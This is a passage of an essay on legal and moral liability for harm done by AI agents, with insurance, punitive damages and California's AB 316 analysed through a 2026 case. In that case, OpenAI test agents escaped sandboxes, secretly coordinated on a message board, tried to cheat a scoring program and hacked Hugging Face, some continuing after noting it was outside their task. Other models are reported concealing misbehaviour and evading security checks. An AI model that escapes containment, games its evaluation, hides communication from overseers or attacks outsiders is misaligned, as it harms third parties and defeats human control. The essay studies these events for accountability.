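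If the firm's assets are A, its payoff is max(X, −A). This is an option again, except that losses stop at A instead of zero. In the example, the gamble is bad for the firm only if its assets exceed 180.

Such a firm can even profit from not knowing how bad the damage will be. Suppose it can pay at most $500,000. If one agent's incidents always cost outsiders $400,000, the firm pays $400,000 each time. If another agent's incidents are equally likely to cost nothing or $800,000, the average damage is the same, but the firm pays $250,000 on average, so it would prefer the less predictable agent.

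The economist Steven Shavell extended the legal term "judgment-proof" to anyone who can't pay the full amount a court awards. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he notes that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He describes how an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear power station that could cause billions of dollars in losses, though it would not build the station if it had to cover those losses. The company might then also spend too little on safety.

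To illustrate the second problem, suppose the firm with assets of 50 could install a barrier for 4 that would halve the chance of damage. The barrier would prevent 15 in expected damage. Under strict liability, it would save the firm only 2.5 in expected payments and add 1 to its expected earnings. That total of 3.5 is less than the barrier's price, so the firm wouldn't buy it. Under a negligence rule that required the barrier, the firm would owe nothing if it had one. That would save it 5 in expected payments, so it would install the barrier. Shavell concludes that a negligence rule gives firms with few assets a stronger reason to take care.

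Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care could run the system without paying for the damage that still occurred. Courts also judge care fairly narrowly. Weil observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a car accident they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out that a negligence rule may also discourage testing, whereas under strict liability companies have less to fear from evidence of danger because they must pay either way.

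A firm can also arrange to have few assets. Commenters on the same post suggest that firms could set up shell companies to absorb the liability for dangerous models. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi complained that its owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable.

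Courts can sometimes make a parent company or the shareholders pay, and Shavell thinks this reduces risk if those parties have money of their own and can control the firm. The law can also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause millions of dollars in damage but have expected losses of only $100,000, which its owner might gladly pay. Regulators can also require safety measures directly if they know which ones work. A director who has little to fear from the firm's bankruptcy may still fear prison, though criminal punishment is also costly for society.

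### Making the operator buy insurance

Many governments require drivers to have liability insurance, and they could require the same of operators of dangerous systems. In the example above, insurance for the full 300 would cost at least 30, because the insurer would have a 10% chance of paying out. If required to buy it, a firm that expected to gain 18 would give up the plan. The firm would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because it would be spending 30 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Shavell makes the same point about a person with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. Seven-tenths of the cost of full insurance would cover losses that the person would otherwise never have to bear.

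Insurance can bring what a person expects to pay closer to the damage they risk causing, even if it covers only part of the loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage. Without insurance, that person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected damage of $10,000.

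Whether insurance also makes people more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. If it can see whether the firm has installed the barrier, it can halve the premium from 30 to 15 for a firm that has, and the firm will spend 4 to save 15. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way. A fully insured firm would then gain only 1 in extra earnings from the barrier and would not buy it. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance may then do more harm than requiring a minimum level of assets. The premium also comes out of the firm's own money, leaving it with less to lose.

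An insurer could probably check whether the company's agent can reach outside machines, but would have more trouble finding out whether the night-shift engineer reads the logs. A sensible policy would therefore require barriers the insurer can inspect and leave the company to pay part of any loss.

Insurers would also have to put a price on a danger they don't understand well. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion in Washington of whether AI companies should have to buy insurance under a scheme like the one for American nuclear power. The panellists warned that insurance for AI would be hard to price because AI changes quickly and because different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses. The second problem is especially serious for an insurer, because a thousand companies running agents with the same flaw may all make a claim on the same day, whereas only a few of a thousand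 insured drivers are likely to crash in any week.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes it easier for victims of nuclear accidents to claim compensation but limits how much power companies can owe. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, objects that such a limit makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims. If the purpose is to discourage very large risks, the limit again lets the operator keep the gains from a gamble while capping its losses. Weil would instead require more insurance for more dangerous AI models, according to an advertisement for a talk by him (Harvard College, 2026).

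### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance. A firm facing that prospect has no financial reason to care whether the disaster would kill one million people or two. Weil proposes charging firms for these risks while they can still pay. When a system does limited damage that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the damage plus an extra amount for the risk of catastrophe.

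In his example, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do far more damage.

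Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the extra payment S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. C_P is the claimant's loss, and C_T is the total harm the firm can be expected to compensate. E_P measures how closely the claimant's kind of injury is connected to the risk of disaster. If a precaution that halves the risk of the injury also halves the risk of disaster, E_P is 1. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries the firm can compensate.

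Suppose the regional hospital disaster described earlier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost $500 million. N would then be $500,000. If the clinic lost $400,000 and the expected total of smaller losses was $2 million, its share would be one-fifth. The company would owe the clinic an extra $100,000 if the connection to the larger disaster was average, and $200,000 if it was twice as close. If a courier dropped the agent's server on a visitor's foot, the visitor would get nothing extra, because preventing such accidents would not reduce the risk to hospitals.

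Lawyers call payments beyond compensation punitive damages, and courts usually reserve them for especially bad conduct. Weil wants them to be available even without malice or recklessness, because their purpose here is to charge for a risk. He suggests that part of the money could go to a fund for AI safety. Courts would estimate N from what a reasonable person would have known when the firm made its decision, so news of the accident should not raise the estimate. The estimate would still be very uncertain. If the chance of the hospital disaster were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the company would owe ten times as much.

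The proposal also depends on near misses being common. Weil calculates that the extra payments can cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as the most that insurance could pay if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only 10 times as large if there are 10. Firms might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, the company could train its agent not to delete small files but leave it able to take over a hospital. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger but says courts should give great weight to how closely each injury is connected to the larger risk.

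### Benefits that go to other people

Full liability can also stop firms from running useful systems. Suppose the system in the earlier example has a 90% chance of producing benefits worth 100, of which the firm receives 20 and other people receive 80, and still has a 10% chance of causing damage of 300. The expected total benefit, after subtracting the damage, is 60 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300). But if the firm has to pay for all the damage, it expects to lose 12 (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12) and won't run the system.

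Weil replies that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the cost of liability, the customers through higher prices. Weil (2024) adds in *The limits of liability* that developers and customers receive most of the benefits of more capable AI, while other people bear most of the risk. His reply works when the 80 goes to the firm's customers. If the agent found flaws in widely used software and warned everyone for free, the firm could not recover its costs by charging more.

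Even then, the clinic need not bear the loss. A government could pay the firm for useful discoveries or cover some of its liability from taxes, much as the vaccine programme does. Weil recommends prizes and subsidies for AI safety research for a similar reason, since a firm cannot keep all the benefits of its discoveries to itself.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection to strict liability. Many injured people already have health insurance, so if AI companies must also insure against the same injuries, people pay for overlapping cover, partly through the companies' higher prices. If strict liability does not make AI systems safe enough to justify this extra cost, it could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. This is a good reason for insurers to avoid duplication where they can. The objection is less persuasive in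 the clinic's case, because the clinic is not a customer of the company and does not pay its higher prices.

### When a payment becomes a price

If a company can run a dangerous agent as long as it pays for the damage, it may see the payment as the price of running it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described something similar in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Several day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and this continued after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a fee for extra childcare.

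This does not prove that liability makes companies more careless, because the fine was small, and a company that had to pay for everything its agent destroyed might face ruin. But the company may still conclude that it has done nothing wrong as long as its savings exceed the damages. A supporter of corporate criminal liability in the 2026 forum discussion also weighs fines against profits, hoping that companies will invest enough in safety to keep the fines far smaller.

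In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways for the law to protect what people own. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must get the owner's consent. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without consent but must pay a price set by a court. If the company only ever has to pay damages, the clinic's records are protected only by a liability rule, the weaker of the two.

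A company that runs its agent recklessly still deserves blame even after paying for the harm, and a court should be able to order it to stop. Otherwise a rich company could buy permission to be reckless when a poor one couldn't afford to.

### When nobody is left to pay

After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no court to order payment and no company to make it. Weil notes that nobody could bring a lawsuit over human extinction. The operator would die too, but its own life and property would be a tiny part of the harm, and an operator that thinks only of itself would count only that part. It might also accept a risk to its own life that others would refuse.

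Weil's extra damages can help if there are near misses before the catastrophe. If near misses are unlikely, he thinks governments may need to require approval before a developer can release a system, as they do for new drugs. But he doubts that any regulator can currently write rules that would make advanced AI safe, short of a worldwide ban on systems above some level of capability. If he is right, regulators would often have to refuse approval because nobody could show that the danger was small enough.

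Liability has little effect on some operators even when there is plenty of time to sue. Weil points out that it may be hard to collect damages from a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country. Governments can often refuse to be sued, and their officials usually care more about political consequences than about damages. Inspections and votes may do more than liability to restrain a ministry that runs the agent.

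### Keeping a choice open by waiting

Economists also use the word "option" for the value of putting off a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land that nobody could restore afterward. People who wait may learn more about what the land is worth, and they can still develop it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about average results.

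Suppose the company thinks its agent is equally likely to produce a net benefit of 20 for everyone or a net loss of 10. If it switches the agent on now, the average result is 5. Another month of trials on the closed network would reduce the result by 2 but show which outcome to expect. The company would then run the agent only if it was beneficial, so the average result of waiting is 8 (0.5 × 20 − 2). Starting immediately is a good gamble, but waiting is better as long as the trials reduce the result by less than 5. If the trials could give only a rough indication, waiting would be worth less.

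Before subtracting the cost of the trials, the expected result of waiting is the average of max(X, 0), the same formula as for the operator that escapes its losses. But waiting avoids the bad outcome for everyone, while that operator leaves its losses for other people to bear.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should keep their options open on AI. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers so that they can act quickly if they need to. They think the technology's development is too hard to predict and that bad rules are hard to remove. For example, they think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution from other fuels. They also warn that governments cannot wait for clear evidence of danger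 before they start to prepare, because recruiting experts and building institutions takes years.

The proposal preserves the government's choices, but the clinic may lose its own in the meantime. There is reason to delay a rule that would be hard to repeal, and also to delay running an agent that could do irreversible damage. The government can delay detailed rules and still require operators to test dangerous systems in isolation.

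## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. Hugging Face was not taking part in the tests. OpenAI was the agents' operator, because it had built the models and chose to run them. The case is similar enough to the example of the company and the clinic to test the argument on real events.

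### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it left off some of the safeguards that customers' models have. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers with little or no connection to anything outside them.

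According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's service and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents inside its own network, and on 20 July its staff connected this with the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended.

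*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days that two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI's offices. It reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat the program that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some continued even after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

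Greenblatt (2026) writes in a shorter post with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The attack did not help the agents with their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had an answer that the company's scoring program would have accepted.

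### What OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after an earlier incident had interrupted them. To judge that decision fairly, we have to ask what OpenAI knew that day. The table lists the main warnings in OpenAI's own publications.

| When | What had happened | Who at OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | A model built for long tasks got out of its sandbox and posted its work on a public website | The people supervising its use, who paused access to it |
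| Late May | Agents left each other messages on a shared server and reached the internet without permission | An internal team, which saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security alarm led to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared server, which had stopped working under their activity | The staff handling the incident, who took the server offline and later rebuilt it |

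OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model in the first row. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one spent an hour looking for a way around them. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and wrote openly that it was evading a security check. OpenAI did not describe these incidents until 20 July, but it must have known about them before the attack, because it had fixed the problems and restored access to the model several weeks earlier. OpenAI does not link this model to the one that attacked Hugging Face.

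OpenAI also knew that its new models were good at hacking. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, gives Sol a "High" rating for cybersecurity, which under OpenAI's rules means a model could make large-scale cyberattacks much easier. OpenAI had already given Sol that rating when it previewed the model to selected partners, which *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) dates to 26 June. The rating does not cover the research model, though OpenAI calls that model highly capable and similar in scale to Sol.

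On the day of the preview, METR (2026) reported that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour, a finding based partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns more generally that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to begin running on a small scale without people's knowledge. METR also called Sol's visible misbehaviour a reassuring sign, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. Some of the same evidence that can now look like a clear prediction of the attack could therefore partly reassure well-informed outsiders in June.

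### Warnings that are harder to confirm

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no extra security followed. The reporters saw messages that support part of this account but relied on unnamed employees for the rest. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses.

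If the account is accurate, the executives had good reason to check how staff were monitoring the tests. Their decision would also be harder to defend, because they would have known of a weakness and left it unfixed to meet a deadline. The account does not show that they expected agents to attack another company.

In July, Reuters' *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* cited three unnamed people who said that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. One of them also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether either was connected with the attack, and an OpenAI spokeswoman said that the article contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI has since confirmed that agents were leaving one another notes from May onwards, but the claim about the monitoring systems still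 rests on one unnamed source.

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent odd files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He told Reuters, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. That may be true, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff saw the activity at the time. The discovery is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI should have been watching more closely than that it ignored a known danger.

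OpenAI wrote in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", acknowledging only that it had a chance to act. Reuters later overstated this by reporting that OpenAI had said the signals should have triggered one, which would come close to admitting fault.

### Whether the premises are true of OpenAI

The argument requires that the operator could have chosen not to run the system, and OpenAI had that choice. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone forced it to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI can fairly say that it needs such tests to decide which safeguards a model requires before release, but while this may justify running them, it does not mean that OpenAI had to. This reason is also weaker for the research model, which was never meant for release, although OpenAI might want to know how dangerous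 that model was to use internally.

The argument also requires that the operator knew it was exposing other people to a certain kind of serious damage, in this case agents leaving the sandbox and breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI had clearly considered something close to this, because its technical report lists unauthorised outside connections among the risks that its controls addressed. By 7 July it also had evidence that agents would keep looking for a way out and could take over a server. This was evidence of a danger to outsiders even though, as far as OpenAI's staff knew, the agents had so far attacked only the company's own systems. Once an agent can reach the internet, the skills it used on OpenAI's server will work on someone else's. A barrier that agents cannot get through would protect both.

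OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, and it may not have foreseen that hundreds of them would work together. But a careful operator could have foreseen a break-in without foreseeing the message board's part in it, just as the workmen in the Edinburgh explosion could foresee a burn but not how it would happen.

That makes the harm foreseeable, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew it was running this risk. OpenAI had removed credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and restricted the requests agents could make to the server, so it may have believed that its barrier now worked. It has not published what the people who approved the restart believed about the remaining danger. They may have judged it small, or may never have asked whether agents that had found one way out would find another.

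The knowledge was also spread among different people. One team saw agents reach the internet in May, and on-call staff saw the message board in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident in July did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI knew enough to expect an attempt to break out if we combine what all its employees knew, but the record does not show that any single decision-maker knew enough.

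Neither way of deciding what a company knows is quite satisfactory. A company that could never know more than its best-informed executive would benefit from keeping its teams apart. But it would be misleading to say that OpenAI consciously accepted a danger if nobody there had combined what its teams knew. The published evidence supports a charge of negligence, meaning that OpenAI should have known of the danger. A charge of recklessness would need evidence of what the people who approved the restart had read or heard. On Duff's view, OpenAI has to answer for the attack in either case, and what it knew affects only how good its answer is.

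The break-in departed from what OpenAI intended, so it falls under premise 4. But OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, and its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded them for getting results in forbidden ways. In one case, an agent got a high score by copying a program it was supposed to recreate. Someone could therefore describe the attack as the agents doing what their training had taught them. This would not help OpenAI, because it would then have to explain the training as well as the test.

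Hugging Face's systems had flaws, and some of its users had left credentials exposed on the internet. Both were causes of the damage, as the clinic's weak password was, but only OpenAI's own agents used them to attack Hugging Face.

### Precautions before the attack and actions after it

As precautions, OpenAI isolated the agents, controlled their connections, monitored the network for suspicious activity and repaired the server before it restarted the tests. The agents got out on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw, and it would be unreasonable to blame OpenAI merely for not having found it. It is harder to explain why one flaw was enough to let them out. OpenAI itself now recommends several independent barriers, so that agents have to defeat all of them.

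It is also unclear why the tests had so little supervision. To measure how well a model hacks, OpenAI had to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. But a separate system that watches an agent and stops it when it attacks an outsider would not spoil the measurement. OpenAI had such a review system for its products. When it later ran this on records from the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI did not have that result in July, but it knew then that it was running the agents without the system.

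Outsiders have not settled these questions. Greenblatt says his team's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the damage or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but most of what the public knows about the precautions still comes from OpenAI.

After 20 July, OpenAI acted much more firmly. It blocked the test, shut down the research model and its relatives, locked away the files needed to run them and delayed its largest training projects. It also let the outside researchers read more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. A responsible operator should take such steps after causing damage, and Hugging Face is better off because OpenAI took them, but they do not make the decision of 7 July any better or worse.

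An operator that has to answer for harm should also tell the people affected before someone else finds out. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it. But according to Nolan (2026), a group of its agents had earlier taken over a German wiki site, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. If so, OpenAI could have given the site's owners an explanation but did not.

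### When several organisations are involved

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins similar to OpenAI's during their own tests in the following weeks. The New York Times also names Google, and reports that the models attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge.

Blame depends partly on when a test took place. A developer that ran a hacking test in the spring could not have learned from the Hugging Face attack, but one that ran such a test in August should have checked its sandbox first. A mistake in setting up a test would also complicate the argument's distinction between intended and unintended behaviour. If an engineer tells an agent to attack a practice server but types in the address of a real one, the agent follows its instructions exactly but produces a result nobody intended. The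 developer is still responsible, because it was running a tool for breaking into computers and had to check its target.

OpenAI built, ran and tested its own models, but a developer may hire another firm to test one. Suppose the testing firm builds the closed network and leaves an internet connection open by mistake. Both organisations are operators, because the developer chose to commission the test and the firm chose to run it. The developer knows more about how the model behaves, while the firm knows more about the network. If the developer had seen the model escape from sandboxes and did not tell the firm, it is responsible for failing to warn them. If it gave a clear warning and the firm still did not check the connection, the firm deserves most of the blame, but the developer should still be able to explain why it trusted the firm with the model.

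A developer's customers can also be responsible. The company in the clinic example bought its agent from a developer, and its own trials showed that the agent was dangerous. It chose to run the agent after seeing those results, so it cannot pass the clinic's complaint on to the developer. But if the developer had seen the same behaviour and kept quiet, both would have to answer to the clinic. The developer would have a stronger defence if it had supplied safeguards that the company then removed. Such safeguards can greatly reduce the danger. OpenAI found after the attack that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings when it ran with the instructions and controls of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

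The organisations can split the clinic's losses, with the developer paying a third, for example, and the company the rest, but they can't split the duty to explain in the same way. As Kiener argues, each must account for its own part in the whole event. Even after paying its third, the developer still has to explain why it told nobody what it knew.

### Blaming the nearest person

Inside an organisation, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Porter and colleagues apply the term to the safety driver in the Uber crash.

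One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public blame fell on them. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at this kind of flying, and that it handed over control at the most difficult moment.

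The on-call staff at OpenAI who advised on 27 June that the test did not have to stop are easy to blame for the attack on Hugging Face, but an alarm about hacking may not have looked unusual in a test meant to make agents hack. They also did not make the last decision before the attack. OpenAI found a much more serious problem on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents attacked Hugging Face after that.

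The on-call staff should still explain their advice. Before anyone blames them, we would need to know whether they had heard about the agents that reached the internet in May, what their instructions were, and whether they had the power to stop a test. It would also matter whether they knew that executives wanted the tests finished quickly, as employees claim in The New York Times, because people who are afraid to delay a release have less power to stop a test than their job description suggests.

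Blaming only "OpenAI" is also a mistake, because it ignores who decided what. Employees told the newspaper that the company's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. An inquiry could start with those two, but this does not show that either of them saw the alarm in June or approved the restart in July. The two employees who sent the warnings worked close to the tests and did what their position required. If their account is true, the people they warned have more to explain than they do.

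### Stopping before anyone gets hurt

Operators are also responsible for decisions they make before any damage occurs, and some of OpenAI's were cautious. When its long-running model escaped from its sandbox, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong and added a system that could interrupt the model. It did this although the model had done nothing worse to outsiders than post unwanted code on a public site. That response makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody would have stopped a system on such evidence before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might argue that the cases differ because people were using the long-running model for real work, while ExploitGym ran in what it believed to be a secure environment, but this argument was weaker after 5 July, when it knew that agents had taken over part of that environment.

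In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and it paused training of its most advanced models. The New York Times reports that on 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. By then it had the Hugging Face attack and about a dozen other incidents to learn from, so it would be unfair to say it should have been equally cautious in early July. But the decision shows that a leading developer can hold back a model even when it has competitors and a planned release date.

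OpenAI will get less credit for this decision than it would for visibly preventing a disaster, because nobody will ever know what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. The decision was still good if the researchers' concerns were serious and OpenAI had no other adequate way to address them. An operator that released the model despite the same concerns would have made a worse decision, even if the release caused no harm and the result was better.

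Cancelling a release protects only the people the released model might have harmed. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never offered to customers. If OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but kept training and testing it in the same way, outsiders would still have been exposed to an agent that could get out. The pause in training was therefore at least as important as the cancelled release. To justify ending the pause, OpenAI will have to show what has changed in how it runs its models.

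## How law treats the defence that the AI acted on its own

When someone sues a company over a break-in by its AI agent, the company may reply that nobody there ordered the break-in, intended it or knew about it. An AI agent can't be sued or punished. If it acted on its own, and no person or organisation did anything wrong, nobody seems to be liable.

A company using this defence argues that the AI's decision broke the causal link between the company's conduct and the damage, as a saboteur's decision might. It also argues that the law requires somebody to have known or intended something, and that nobody did. Legislators can rule out the causal argument in a single sentence, but to rule out the argument about states of mind, they would have to change what a claimant or prosecutor must prove.

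Courts were unreceptive to the claim that an AI caused harm on its own even before legislators acted. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on this defence, discusses the case and notes that no defendant is known to have won with such an argument. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) adds that under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, a computer program is an instrument of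 the person using it, not an agent in the legal sense.

The claim about states of mind is harder to dismiss, because legal rules differ in what they require the defendant to have known. The table begins with the rule that requires the least knowledge.

| Rule | Status | What the defendant must have known |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Nothing, but a manufacturer may escape if nobody could have discovered the defect |
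| Negligence | In force | Nothing, if a reasonable person would have known of the danger |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, test for developers | Bill in the US Congress | That the agent could hack, or facts that gave reason to think so |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, test for operators | Bill in the US Congress | That it was running the agent, which must also have caused damage "recklessly" |
| California's computer crime law | In force | That it was accessing a computer, or causing access to it, without permission |

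### California's ban on the defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 only removes a defence and leaves these requirements unchanged, so it is not in the table. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In the running example, the ban would apply to both the company that ran the agent and the developer that sold it.

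The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 316* reproduces, still allows defendants any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason for escaping liability that the defendant must raise and prove. It also allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to an earlier version because they feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about what the AI did, even where that evidence was relevant to these three subjects.

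If the clinic sues the company for negligence in California, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to wipe the server. It can still argue that its trials gave no sign of danger, that the clinic's weak password contributed to the loss, or that the developer hid what it knew. In Duff's terms, the company can no longer point to the agent to deny that it has anything to answer for, but it may still offer an excuse. This is close to the moral argument, which also rejects the agent's independence as a defence but allows for a good answer.

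The two defences may be hard to separate in court. A company can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent doing what this one did, and it could support both arguments with the same logs. A judge could let the company use the logs to show what a careful operator would have expected, but not to suggest that the agent should bear the responsibility instead.

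AB 316 does not go as far as the moral argument, because it makes nobody liable. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee points out. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, argued, much as Honoré did, that people who benefit from AI must also accept its risks, but it conceded that the bill would not make a claimant's case any easier to prove. The bill also applies only to civil defendants, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). A company facing a criminal charge could still argue that the AI acted on its own, though that defence might not succeed.

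Even in a civil case, AB 316 may not help a claimant who has to prove knowledge. If a law covers only people who knowingly access a computer, a company that says "none of us knew" is denying something the claimant has to prove, not using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

### The first suit over the Hugging Face attack

That problem arises in the suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an American nonprofit, brought against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. As far as LASST knew, OpenAI's agents had not attacked LASST itself. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

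LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists the alleged violations as knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission or causing such access, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking.

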